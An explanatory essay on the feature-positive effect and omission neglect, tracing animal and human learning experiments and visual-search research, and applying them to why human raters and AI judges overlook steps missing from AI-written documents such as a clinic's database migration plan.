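# The feature-positive effect and why people fail to notice what is missing

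## The effect, its terms and the rating problem

The feature-positive effect is the finding that people and other animals learn to tell two things apart faster when a distinguishing feature marks the correct one than when it marks the incorrect one. Psychologists first described the effect in pigeons in the 1960s and have since reported it in rats, cats, monkeys, children and adults. Related work on perception and judgement has found that people often overlook what a scene or description leaves out. In the last few years, researchers have asked a similar question about documents written by AI systems. Somebody has to decide whether such a document is good enough, and it can lack something it needed even when every sentence is correct.

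### A plan with a missing step

Suppose a small clinic asks an AI system to plan the move of its patient records to a new database. In the two-page plan, staff stop entering data on Friday at six. A technician copies the old database to a backup drive, and a script converts the records and loads them into the new system. Two nurses compare fifty records by hand, the clinic opens on Monday, and two weeks later the technician wipes the old server. Every sentence in the plan is correct, the commands work, and the field names match. But nobody restores the backup onto a spare machine to check that it opens. If the conversion damaged records that the nurses did not compare, and the backup file is cut short or locked with a key nobody kept, the clinic loses those records when the technician wipes the server.

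Companies do sometimes have to rely on a backup at short notice. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) describes how GitLab, which hosts software projects, announced that it had accidentally deleted production data and might have to restore from backup. GitLab lost data and hours of service. Its published disaster-recovery policy includes regular testing of its restore procedures, so it is normal to expect a restore test in a plan of this kind.

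A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares AI outputs and whose verdicts may be used to train or approve the system, then reads the plan line by line. She checks that the copy command covers the whole database and that the allergy field is converted to the right format, and both are correct. She reaches the end with no objection, though she has not been careless, because she looked for a reason to reject each sentence and no sentence contained one.

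Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give the clearest account of why this happens. They studied language models that write answer keys and test suites for other systems. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry in an answer key because it is there to read, but to notice a missing entry she has to think of it herself, which was the author's job. Similarly, the rater has to do part of the planning herself to find the gap in the clinic's plan. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives much the same explanation for worked solutions to problems. A reader can spot an inserted claim that does not belong by looking at the claim, but has to reconstruct the intended derivation to notice a missing step.

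Both papers are about language models, but their reasoning concerns the structure of the task, which is the same for a human reader. Whether human reviewers catch fewer omissions than false statements is an empirical question, and the few direct studies do not all find that they do.

### What ratings are for

Developers use ratings to train models, and Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Finally, they sample outputs from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy, used because nobody can write down a precise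 formula for what people want from an answer. If raters overlook a missing restore test, the preference data will not record the omission as a fault.

People also rate plans in order to approve them. In the user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants reviewed a step-by-step plan drafted by a language model and could edit it before an AI agent carried it out. Each step had a delete button, but to add a step, participants had to choose its position and write the text. With that interface, the clinic's rater could delete a bad step in one click, but she could add the restore test only if she had already thought of it.

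The rater is increasingly another language model, called an AI judge, which developers prompt to score or criticise a document because human reading is slow and expensive. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using the kind of medical notes that "AI scribes" write. These scribes are software that turns a consultation into a draft note. The paper also includes the full text of a prompt from the researchers' own commercial evaluation service. The prompt assigns the model the role of clinical safety reviewer and has it check each place where the note's wording differs from the transcript. It excludes omissions: "Flagging is for things that are wrong, not things that are missing." A document can therefore pass even if it leaves something out.

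### Definitions

In the strict sense, the feature-positive effect is faster learning when a distinguishing feature marks the rewarded or correct case than when it marks the other case. A classroom exercise in Tufts University's *Concepts* illustrates it. Students see pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 724 and 639, choose one from each pair and learn at once whether they were correct. One number in every pair contains a 4. In the feature-positive task, the number with the 4 is correct, and the vast majority of students find the rule within ten trials. In the feature-negative task, the number without the 4 is correct, and a student will almost certainly not find the rule within twenty. The pairs are identical in both tasks, so a student already watching for the 4 would need no more trials in one than in the other. This is a teaching demonstration, and the results of controlled experiments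 are less clear-cut.

The feature-positive effect concerns learning over many trials, with feedback after each. A rater reads the clinic's plan once, and probably nobody ever tells her what she missed. The laboratory result is therefore a reason to suspect that she will have trouble with missing steps, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much. Omission neglect, the failure to notice missing information or to allow for it when forming a judgement, is closer to her situation.

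An omission is something a document should contain but does not, such as the missing restore test. A commission is something it contains that is false, altered or invented, such as a copy command that names the wrong database. Whether an absence counts as an omission depends on the document's required items, which are the facts, steps or risks that a complete document of its kind would contain. People can reasonably disagree about what these are. A plan that listed every conceivable precaution would be useless to the technician who has to follow it on Friday night.

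Fox and colleagues point out that a concise medical note can legitimately leave out things the patient said, so their test, which counts every established fact missing from the note, is stricter than good clinical practice. When they had two leading language models grade how much each detail mattered, the models agreed barely more often than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written grading guide, kappa rose to 0.662, although the models and the details compared had also changed.

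A companion audit shows how much an error count can depend on the standard used. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected candidate errors of every kind, including omissions, from notes by three commercial scribes and had an AI model decide which were genuine. Under a strict instruction to refute a candidate wherever a refutation was defensible, the model accepted 9.3% as genuine. The same model accepted 79.0% on the same evidence when given a lenient instruction. Any count of what a document omits should therefore be reported with the standard used.

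Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from planted-error studies, in which researchers insert known flaws into documents and count how many the reviewers catch. The detection rate is the share of flawed documents that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that they wrongly flag. Judging a reviewer requires both. For example, a rater might read a hundred clinic plans, fifty of which lack a restore test. If she flags thirty of those fifty, her detection rate is 60%. But if she also flags twenty-eight of the fifty complete plans, her false-alarm rate is 56%, and her flags give almost no information about whether a plan is complete.

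Anyone looking for omissions risks raising false alarms, because a sufficiently suspicious reader can always find something that a document leaves out. One method that Fox and colleagues tried listed every fact in the transcript and checked each against the note. Its scores were a good indicator of omissions, but the obvious rule of flagging any note with a missing fact flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. Fox and colleagues count detection as usable only if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance and the false-alarm rate is 10% or lower.

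### Three kinds of absence

How hard it is to find an omission depends heavily on what the reader can compare the document with. The reader may have a source document, a known list or template, or only their own knowledge of the subject.

A reader who has a source can look for omissions by comparing the text with it. If the clinic's staff had agreed the steps of the move at a meeting, and the rater had the minutes, she could look for each step in the plan. Fox and colleagues' judges could make this kind of comparison because they had the transcript of the consultation as well as the note. *AbsenceBench* (2025) uses a simpler version of the task, in which language models receive an original text and an edited copy and have to identify what the editor removed. Comparing a note with a transcript is harder because the note is a reworded, compressed version of what people said. It may also repeat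 facts. In Fox and colleagues' notes, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, a plan might lack a restore test but mention "the restored backup" in its section on risks, which makes the omission harder to notice.

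A known list that wasn't written for this particular clinic can do a similar job. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, notes that federal rules require organisations covered by the health-privacy law HIPAA to have a contingency plan, and that such plans specify how to recover record systems and reach backup copies. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a checklist from the US government's office for health information technology, recommends thirteen practices, one of which is that critical patient data and software settings are "regularly backed up and tested". One could read "tested" loosely, but a rater with that line in front of her would find the backup in the clinic's plan, look for the test and not find one. Chen and colleagues study a very clear-cut version of this case. In some of their tasks the model sees a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains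 a double letter", so anyone can compute the complete set of right answers.

Without a source or a list, the reader has to remember what a competent plan for moving patient records would include, then check the plan against that. If she has never had a backup fail, she may not think of the restore test. The solutions with a deleted step in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* are a fairly close parallel, since the judge has to work out what is missing. But a derivation constrains its missing step far more tightly than a plan does. The judges also only had to say whether the answer followed, so it was defensible to pass a solution whose missing step a reader could infer.

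Most studies test omissions against a source or a known list, because researchers cannot score a reviewer for overlooking an omission unless they are certain that something was omitted. That certainty is hard to reach even with transcripts. Fox and colleagues first considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key, but when they audited 98 of them with AI models, they found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. A plan usually has no transcript to check against. Many different plans would serve the clinic well, none of them is the original, and experts would list different required items.

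Someone rating a plan, then, usually has only her own knowledge to go on, and researchers have measured this case least. If somebody fetches ONC's checklist, the missing restore test becomes an absence from a known list, but that person has to know the checklist exists and see that it applies to a database move. No general list will include, for example, the laboratory that still sends its results to the old server's address.

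### Three neighbouring phenomena

Omission bias, a separate effect, is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, as when a parent minds a small risk from a vaccine more than a larger risk from the disease it prevents. The parent knows about both options and the bias affects how she weighs them, whereas the clinic's rater doesn't notice the missing restore test and so never weighs it. The two effects could well combine. A rater who did notice the missing test might still mark the plan down less for it than for an instruction to delete the backup, even if she thought both equally dangerous to the records.

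Inattentional blindness is the failure to see a visible object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes between basketball players in a video, and many do not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Viewers who know to look for the gorilla see it easily. The equivalent in the clinic's plan would be a rater who was busy checking field names and missed a step that wipes the old server before the copy has finished. A second reading that focused on the order of the steps would probably catch this overlooked commission, but it would not reveal that the restore test is missing.

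Change blindness, the failure to notice a difference between two successive views of a scene, is the closest of the three. Writers on omission neglect sometimes count it as a form of their subject, and some of the changes people miss are disappearances. But people also miss additions and substitutions, and change blindness always involves an earlier view to compare with. The rater in the example saw only one draft of the clinic's plan, and it never included a restore test. A rater who read a first draft with the test and a second draft without it, and saw no difference, would be showing something like change blindness.

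## Learning from a missing feature: experiments with animals, children and adults

### The pigeons and the black dot

The psychologist H. M. Jenkins and his doctoral student Robert Sainsbury ran the original experiments with pigeons at McMaster University in Canada in the late 1960s. Each bird faced a key, a small disc on the chamber wall that was lit from behind. *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature* (Looney and Griffin, 1978) describes one of these studies. The key lit up on every trial, and on some trials it also showed a black dot. Pecking brought food only on trials with the dot for the feature-positive group, and only on trials without it for the feature-negative group.

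Both groups saw the same two displays, and in both tasks the presence or absence of the dot perfectly predicted reward. Reberg and Leclerc (1977) summarise the usual results in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*. Pigeons in the feature-positive task easily learn to peck at the key with the dot and leave the plain one alone, but those in the feature-negative task usually go on pecking at both, despite extensive training. Many of the feature-negative birds in the early studies hardly learned at all, so describing the effect as "faster learning" understates it.

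Other researchers soon found the effect in other species. *Feature-positive and feature-negative learning in the rhesus monkey and pigeon* (1980) describes four monkeys that saw either three green keys or two green keys and a red one. They learned better when responses to the display with the red key were rewarded. In *Feature-positive and feature-negative discrimination learning maintained by negative reinforcement in rhesus monkeys* (1983), McCoy and Yanko used similar displays with monkeys that pressed panels to escape or avoid electric shocks. The feature-positive task was again easier, so the effect does not depend on food or on anything peculiar to birds.

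### Pecking at the feature

Jenkins and Sainsbury explained the effect by where the bird pecks. In the feature-positive task, food follows every appearance of the dot but only half the appearances of the lit key. The dot is the better predictor, so the bird learns to peck at it. When the plain key lights up, there is no dot to peck, and the bird gradually stops pecking.

In the feature-negative task, food never follows the dot. The bird shifts its pecking from the dot to the plain surface around it. That surface looks the same on both kinds of trial, and food follows it half the time, which is enough to keep a hungry pigeon pecking. Because the bird has moved away from the dot, it also takes little notice of the one mark that distinguishes the trials on which it should stop.

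Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, calls this the simultaneous discrimination theory, because the bird first learns to choose between two parts of a single display. The first of his three experiments tested whether feature-positive birds concentrate their pecks on the feature, and the second tested whether feature-negative birds avoid it. The third used compact displays, with the elements close together. If feature-negative birds fail because they peck at one part of the display and overlook another, moving the parts together should help them, since they can hardly peck at one without seeing the other. He reported that all three experiments supported the theory.

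The explanation later became part of a broader account, sign-tracking, which holds that animals approach and peck at whatever best predicts food. This account explains the pigeons' behaviour well, and suggests that their failure results more from where they look than from an inability to understand absence. But it applies only when the animal can see and move towards the feature, and the effect also appears when it can't.

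### Features that an animal cannot peck

Reberg and Leclerc used a tone and a flashing light as signals for sixteen rats that had learned to press a bar for food. For half the rats, a shock followed whenever the two signals came together, and a single signal was safe. For the other half, the shock followed the single signal, and the pair was safe. Rats press the bar less when they expect a shock, so the researchers measured that expectation by counting presses. All the groups learned to fear the dangerous signal at about the same rate, but the rats that were shocked after the pair were much quicker to resume pressing during the safe signal.

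Looney and Griffin's own experiment also used a tone, this time with pigeons. Food followed the green key light on half the trials whether or not the bird pecked, but pigeons peck at such a light anyway. The criterion for learning was roughly twice as many pecks on food trials as on the others. When the tone came just before the light, birds took an average of 4.8 daily sessions to reach the criterion if the tone signalled food, and 8.6 if it signalled no food.

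When the tone and the light came on together, the result reversed. The feature-negative birds reached the criterion in 7.6 sessions on average, while the feature-positive birds hardly pecked. Two of the five feature-positive birds gave virtually no pecks in forty sessions. Sign-tracking predicts this, because the tone was the better predictor of food and competed with the light for the bird's response. So pecks at a key are an imperfect measure of what a bird has learned, since a pigeon that hears the tone and waits at the food tray may know that food is coming.

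The pecking account finds its hardest test when the feature is gone before the trial begins. *Food delivery as a conditional stimulus* (Bottjer and Hearst, 1979) used an extra delivery of food as the feature. In the feature-positive condition, the extra food came only before trials in which the lit key was followed by food. In the feature-negative condition, it came only before trials in which the lit key was not followed by food. The feature-positive birds again learned faster and better, whether the researchers counted pecks or approaches to the key. The lit key looked the same on both kinds of trial, so the birds had to remember whether they had just eaten.

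Bottjer and Hearst argue that their results rule out two further explanations. The first is that the effect depends on "perceptual organization", or how an animal groups the elements of a display into a whole. But food that the bird has already eaten is not part of the display on the key. The second is that feature-negative tasks are harder because they are conditional. The lit key predicts food only if the feature is absent, whereas in an ordinary feature-positive task the dot predicts food by itself. But when they trained individual birds on a conditional discrimination, the same bird still did better with the feature-positive arrangement. They also found no evidence that a more unexpected extra delivery of food made the task easier.

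Performance also depended on the interval between the extra food and the key light. Feature-positive performance suffered at both short and long delays, while feature-negative performance suffered only at longer ones. The size of the feature-positive advantage therefore varied with timing, even in an experiment that showed the effect clearly.

### Why a "no" signal takes longer to form

A more general explanation comes from a model of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In the model, an animal learns from a trial only to the extent that the outcome differs from what it expected. Each element of a display has a strength. A positive strength means that the element predicts the outcome, and a negative strength means that it cancels a prediction made by something else. The animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the elements present. After each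 trial, the strength of every element present changes by

learning rate × (outcome − expectation).

The outcome is 1 when food comes and 0 when it does not, where 1 is also the maximum strength that food can support. Suppose the lit key and the dot both have a learning rate of 0.2 and both start with zero strength. Suppose also that rewarded and unrewarded trials alternate, beginning with a rewarded one. The first two cycles go as follows.

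| Task and trial | Display | Outcome | Expectation | Error | Key afterwards | Dot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-positive, 1 | key and dot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Feature-positive, 2 | key | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Feature-positive, 3 | key and dot | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.288 | 0.328 |
| Feature-positive, 4 | key | 0 | 0.288 | −0.288 | 0.230 | 0.328 |
| Feature-negative, 1 | key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
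| Feature-negative, 2 | key and dot | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Feature-negative, 3 | key | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.328 | −0.04 |
| Feature-negative, 4 | key and dot | 0 | 0.288 | −0.288 | 0.270 | −0.098 |

The two displays differ only in the dot, so the dot's strength is also the difference in what the animal expects from them. After two cycles, that difference is 0.328 in the feature-positive task and 0.098 in the feature-negative task, less than a third as large.

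The first two trials of each task show why. In the feature-positive task, the dot is present when the first food arrives. The animal expected nothing, so the error is at its maximum and the dot gains strength immediately. In the feature-negative task, the dot first appears on a trial without food, and it can become a "no" signal only if the animal was expecting food. After one rewarded trial the key has a strength of just 0.2, so the animal is slightly disappointed and the dot's strength falls by only 0.04. If training had begun with the key and dot and no food, the animal would have had no expectation to correct and would have learned nothing. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a paper on how pigeons recognise objects, calls this two-stage process a signature of error-driven learning, because the animal must learn to respond before it can learn to hold back.

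The feature-negative learner takes longer, but both learners eventually tell the displays apart perfectly. With the same numbers, the dot's strength rises above 0.5 in the fifth cycle of the feature-positive task but doesn't fall below −0.5 until the tenth cycle of the feature-negative task. If training continues indefinitely, the dot approaches 1 in the feature-positive task and the key falls back to 0. In the feature-negative task, the key approaches 1 and the dot approaches −1, so their strengths cancel when they appear together.

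That prediction fits Reberg and Leclerc's rats fairly well. Every rat in the feature-negative task made some progress, and by the last four days of training one of the two feature-negative groups had caught up with the feature-positive groups. The prediction fits Jenkins and Sainsbury's pigeons less well, because the model predicts a delay but many of those birds never learned. Something like the pecking account is probably also needed to explain why the birds stopped taking in the dot before it could become a useful signal.

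The model also doesn't easily explain why rats in the feature-negative task learned faster when the added signal was the light than when it was the tone. The light may have been more noticeable, but then it should also have been the better added signal in the feature-positive task, where it gave no advantage. Reberg and Leclerc suggest that a signal may be more noticeable for one kind of outcome than for another, though they admit this needs further experiments. They also raise a simpler possibility, that two signals together are more intense than one, and animals usually learn faster when the more intense stimulus goes with the outcome.

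In this model, an animal learns only about the elements present on a trial. On a feature-negative trial with food, the dot is absent, so the animal learns about the key and nothing about the dot. It eventually succeeds by learning what the dot means on trials where it appears. By contrast, a reader looking for a step missing from a document never sees that step. The model explains why learning a "no" signal takes longer, but not how people think of a feature they have not seen.

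### Adults looking for a rule

Experiments with adults come closer to that problem, because the participants have to work out which feature matters. The best-known study is by Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980). According to Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (2023), participants saw a series of cards, each with four symbols such as a triangle, a square or a star. They guessed whether each card was "good" or "not good", learned whether they were right, and tried to find the rule as soon as they could. Cards with a triangle were good for some participants, and cards without one were good for others. The first group needed 17.8 cards on average to find the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

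Rassin offers several possible reasons for the feature-positive effect. People are more familiar with causes that are present, so those come to mind first. Participants can recognise a present symbol just by looking at the card, but to identify an absent one they have to recall what earlier cards contained. Rassin adds that, in theory, infinitely many things could be absent.

This last reason cannot explain much of Newman, Wolff and Hearst's result, because their cards used a limited set of symbols. If the set contained only the seven that Rassin lists, each card showed four symbols and lacked three, so a participant who kept the whole set in mind would have had fewer absent symbols than present ones to consider. It is more likely that people did not consider the absent symbols at all.

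The distinguishing feature can be a relation between objects. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (1986), McCann, Dykeman and colleagues showed adults cards of letters on which the feature was a match between two letters on one side. Feature-positive participants solved the task in fewer trials than feature-negative participants in all three experiments. In one experiment, participants also learned significantly faster when the matching letters were closer together, and another experiment found a trend in the same direction.

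Prior experience with a feature strongly affects how well learners can learn from its absence. In 1982, Richardson and Massel gave the same adults both kinds of task, with a different letter as the feature in each. According to Rassin's summary, participants found a rule based on a letter's presence after 39 trials and a rule based on a letter's absence after 59. The effect disappeared when people first learned that a letter's presence mattered and then had to learn from the absence of the same letter. Similarly, in the study of monkeys and pigeons with red and green keys, the monkeys did better on the feature-negative task if they had already done the feature-positive one, and four of the pigeons showed the same pattern.

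In both studies, learners who had found out that a feature mattered were better at using its absence. If the clinic's rater has once seen a plan in which a restore test exposed a bad backup, she has in effect done the feature-positive task, and she should more easily notice if the next plan lacks a restore test. The monkeys, however, did worse on the feature-positive task after they had done the feature-negative one.

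### Does the effect follow what people are looking for?

The feature-positive effect might arise because learners expect the answer to be something present and test that first, rather than because they have a general difficulty with absence. If so, the effect should shrink when someone suggests a different kind of hypothesis. Rassin (2014) tested this in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* by telling participants that the solution to a problem might lie in something being absent. The instruction reduced the effect.

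In the 2023 paper, Rassin describes an experiment in which participants saw an example and then solved five problems of the same kind. For some, the answer to the example was the presence of a symbol, and for others it was the absence of one. People did better on problems that matched the example. In a second, supposedly unrelated task, those who had worked on problems about a symbol's presence also showed a stronger preference for information that confirmed what they already thought.

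Some evidence suggests that rule learning cannot fully explain the feature-positive effect. Deubner and Lachnit (1994), in *Does a feature-positive effect occur during classical-conditioning in humans*, looked for the effect in classical conditioning, where a signal comes before an event and the person has no puzzle to solve. They found a substantial effect, and their results did not fully support an explanation based on rule learning. Rats and pigeons also show the effect, and it is hard to believe that they begin with a hypothesis about which kind of rule an experimenter prefers. It seems more likely that people, like other animals, are slow to learn "no" signals, and that a habit of testing present features adds to this difficulty.

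Rassin's 2023 paper also suggests that the effect in adults can be small. He designed a paper test with ten pages, each showing ten rows of symbols, some with a picture of a cat. Participants had to work out what predicted the cat. On five pages it was the presence of a symbol, and on the other five it was the absence of one. A group of 82 students averaged 2.93 out of 5 on the presence pages and 2.52 on the absence pages. Forty per cent did better on the presence pages, 40% did equally well on both, and 20% did better on the absence pages.

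The difference was statistically significant, but the evidence for it was weak, since the data were only 1.5 times as likely if an effect existed as if it did not. All the students also completed the pages in the same order. When another 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, their two scores correlated at only 0.34, so the test does not reliably identify people who are good at noticing absences.

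The format may partly explain the small gap. Newman, Wolff and Hearst's participants saw cards one at a time and had to remember the earlier ones. Rassin's participants had all ten rows in front of them, with no time limit, and could compare a row without the cat to a row with it. Confirming this explanation would require a direct comparison of the two formats, but the difference resembles that between a rater who has only the draft and one who also has a list or source to compare it with.

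### Children who did not show the effect

Sainsbury extended his work to children in 1971, and Reberg and Leclerc count his results among those that resemble the pigeons'. Later experiments with children were less consistent. In 1976 Bitgood, Segrave and Jenkins found that children did poorly on a feature-negative task. Children made many more errors when the experimenters said "yes" after a correct choice and nothing after a wrong one than when they said "yes" after a correct choice and "no" after a wrong one. When the experimenters said nothing after a wrong choice, children had to learn from the missing feedback as well as the missing feature.

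A series of experiments completed in 1985 mostly failed to reproduce the feature-positive effect in young children. The first two used children, materials and procedures like those of earlier studies, and most of the children in the feature-negative task made no errors. The third removed the "no" from the feedback, and errors rose sharply, as Bitgood, Segrave and Jenkins would have predicted. The fourth moved to a different preschool, in case the first one was unusual. More children did badly there, though many still did not. The fifth gave children materials like those other researchers had used with college students, and again found no effect. The effect appeared in the sixth experiment, when college students did a similar task.

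These results may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. If every child solves a task without error, or nobody can solve it, the conditions cannot differ, so the effect may show up only when the difficulty suits the learner. Differences between automated and hand-operated equipment may also have played a part. But it is equally possible that the effect is less robust than the early studies suggested, and its appearance in one preschool but not another gives some support to that view.

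### When the absence is easier to learn

The effect has reversed in some pigeon experiments. In one, the common element was a white field and the feature was a black line, which covered 0.5% of the display for some birds and 7% for others. The feature-positive birds learned faster when the line was small, as usual, but the feature-negative birds learned faster when it was large.

Looney and Griffin report a possible explanation from Morris (1977), that a bird fails the feature-negative task because it can peck at the common element without noticing the feature. This is easy when the feature is a small mark on a large surface, and difficult when the feature is large or the surface is small. Morris found the effect only when a small feature appeared with a relatively large common element. The proposal agrees with Sainsbury's reasoning about compact displays and explains why feature-negative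 birds improve when the feature is hard to miss, but it does not so easily explain why they would overtake the feature-positive birds. Looney and Griffin judged it inadequate because, in their experiment, the feature-negative birds that heard the tone throughout the light could hardly have missed it, yet they learned more slowly than the feature-positive birds that heard it just before the light. Earlier studies had also found a feature-positive effect with tones.

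The simplest form of the Rescorla-Wagner model does not predict the reversal either. A larger feature should have a higher learning rate, but raising the dot's rate from 0.2 to 0.6 in the calculation above speeds learning in both tasks. After two cycles the dot's strength is 0.744 in the feature-positive task and about −0.245 in the feature-negative task, so it is still about three times as large in magnitude in the feature-positive task.

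The display shown between trials can also reverse this kind of asymmetry. In *Asymmetry in the Discrimination of Quantity*, Inman, Honey and Pearce (2015) trained pigeons to distinguish displays of 20 black squares from displays of 5. These displays differ in amount, not in whether a feature is present, but the usual result is similar. When the screen was plain white between trials, the birds learned faster if the 20 squares were paired with food. In the next experiment, the screen showed 288 black squares between trials, and the birds learned faster if the 5 squares were paired with food. Those that had 20 squares paired with food showed no sign of learning after six sessions.

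Inman and colleagues explain both results by generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new stimulus as one would to a similar, familiar one. The birds never get food between trials, so they learn that whatever is on the screen then means "no food", and they extend this to displays that look similar. A display of 5 squares looks more like a white screen than a display of 20 does, so the birds find it easy to learn that 5 squares mean no food and hard to learn the opposite. When the screen shows 288 squares between trials, the display of 20 looks more like the background.

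The same reasoning could apply to a missing dot. A plain display usually looks more like the empty interval between trials than a display with a dot does, and animals have already learned to expect nothing during that interval. This resemblance between absence and the background may contribute to the feature-positive effect. An experimenter can change the background, as Inman and colleagues did. A blank field on a form might have a similar effect for a human reader, but a step omitted from ordinary prose leaves no blank space.

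No single account covers all these results. Looney and Griffin concluded this in 1978, citing Hearst's suggestion that the various examples of the effect might be only superficially related. Rassin quotes a similar complaint from Lotz and colleagues, who studied the effect in adults in 2012. They regard the effect as a robust feature of human learning, but they think no theory of learning explains it satisfactorily without also assuming that learners pay more attention to relevant stimuli than to irrelevant ones.

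## Seeing that something is missing: visual search and change detection

In the learning experiments, people and animals had to discover which feature mattered. In visual search experiments, the researcher tells people what to look for before they begin, but they are still much slower to find a target that differs from its surroundings only by lacking something.

### Circles with and without a line

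In *Search Asymmetry* (1985), Treisman and Souther gave eight students cards showing 1, 6 or 12 circles. In one task, the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its base among plain circles. In the other, it was a plain circle among circles with lines. Half the cards contained a target, and the students pressed one key if they saw it and another if they did not. The table shows how many milliseconds each additional circle added to their response times.

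| Target | Cards with the target | Cards without it |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with a line | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Plain circle | 19.7 | 38.9 |

On these figures, going from 1 circle to 12 added about 44 milliseconds to the students' search for the circle with a line, and about 217 milliseconds to their search for the plain one. They also missed 13.9% of the plain circles on the fullest cards, while error rates in every other condition were below 4%. This is a search asymmetry, in which people find A quickly among Bs but find B slowly among As. Both tasks used the same two shapes, so the asymmetry can't be due to how similar the shapes look.

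The times for the plain circle are what we would expect if people check circles one at a time and stop when they find the target. On a card with *n* circles, they would check (*n* + 1)/2 on average to find the target, but all *n* to be sure it was absent. Each extra circle would therefore add half a check when the target is present and a whole check when it is absent. The measured increases fit this pattern, since 19.7 is very close to half of 38.9.

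Anne Treisman already had a theory that predicted this result. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that vision first registers simple features, such as colours and orientations, across the whole scene at once. It joins these features into objects later, and this requires attention, which moves from one place to the next. In one of their experiments, six people searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Neither colour nor shape alone identified the target, and people seemed to need about 60 milliseconds to check each letter. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search.

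Suppose someone is looking for a circle with a line among plain circles. If their visual system registers a line anywhere on the card, the target must be there, and they can answer without working out which circle the line belongs to. But if they are looking for a plain circle among circles with lines, their visual system registers lines whether or not the target is there, so they have to attend to each circle in turn to see whether it has a line.

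The asymmetry should disappear if something else takes the place of the missing feature. Treisman and Souther tested this by asking people to find a green shape among red and black ones, or a shape that was not green among green ones. People did both quickly, and the number of shapes made little difference. When the target isn't green, people can look for red or black instead, whereas a circle without a line has nothing in the line's place to look for.

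Mixing circles with triangles did not slow people down when they were looking for a shape with a line. When they were looking for a shape without a line and none was present, mixing increased the time each additional shape added to the search from 34.0 to 57.8 milliseconds. Searching for an item that lacks a feature involves examining all the others, so variety among them makes the search harder.

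The main later challenge to feature-integration theory is to its claim that people check items one at a time. Treisman and Souther acknowledged that some models in which people process all the items at once can produce the same search times. Many of these models come from signal detection theory, which treats each perception as a noisy measurement, so a distractor (an item that is not the target) will sometimes look like the target by chance. If each distractor had a 1% chance of doing so, people would mistake a distractor for the target on 1% of cards with one distractor and about 10% of cards with eleven. They would have to look longer at fuller cards to keep their errors down, so search times would rise even if nobody checked the items individually. Such a model could also produce the asymmetry if circles with lines gave more variable signals than plain ones, because people would then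 have more chances to make a mistake on a card full of them.

Men and Schütz (2025), in *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, cite earlier work in which signal-detection models explained many aspects of search, including the effect of the number of items, better than models in which people either detect the target outright or guess. Hoogerbrugge, Wolfe and Hulleman (2026), in *If you know it’s there, do you know where?*, compare two current models that still differ on how people search the region around the point where they are looking. In Wolfe's Guided Search, attention moves from item to item within that region, while in a model by Hulleman and Olivers it doesn't need to. Researchers don't dispute the search times, but the times no longer count as proof that people check items one at a time.

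### Deciding that nothing is there

On the cards without a target, Treisman and Souther's students had to decide when to stop looking. Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020) point out in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli* that when the task is to detect an object, only its presence can provide evidence. People have to infer its absence from their failure to find it. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that this inference also requires them to believe they would have found the object if it had been there. Someone who sees no keys on a clear desk can conclude that the keys are somewhere else, but on a cluttered desk they would have to keep looking.

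Models of visual search therefore include a rule for giving up. In recent versions of Guided Search, a noisy signal builds up during the search, and the person answers "absent" when the signal reaches a threshold. People can adjust this threshold with experience. Chun and Wolfe reported in 1996 that people who had just missed a target took longer to answer "absent" the next time.

But people also have to decide when to stop searching on the very first trial, before they have any experience of the task. In *Efficient search termination without task experience*, Mazor and Fleming gave 1,187 people recruited online only twelve trials each, after a short practice with other shapes. The target was a red dot. The other items were either all blue dots, which would make a red dot stand out, or a mixture of blue dots and red squares, which would not. Unknown to the participants, the first four displays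 never contained the target. On those displays, each additional item increased the time people took to answer "absent" by an average of 0.15 milliseconds when everything was blue and 18.41 milliseconds when the display was mixed. People could therefore tell which search they could safely end early before they had found any red dots. A second experiment, with 887 people, extended the result to searches based on shape.

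Mazor and Fleming argue that people can tell at a glance that a display contains no red only if they know that a red dot would have caught their eye. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that people simply see the absence of red, without knowing anything about their own vision, but an earlier finding that Mazor describes supports their view. People quickly find an inverted N among normal Ns because the unfamiliar letter stands out. When there is no inverted N, however, they take longer with every additional letter, as though they were checking each one. Mazor suggests that they keep looking longer than they need to because they don't know an inverted N would stand out.

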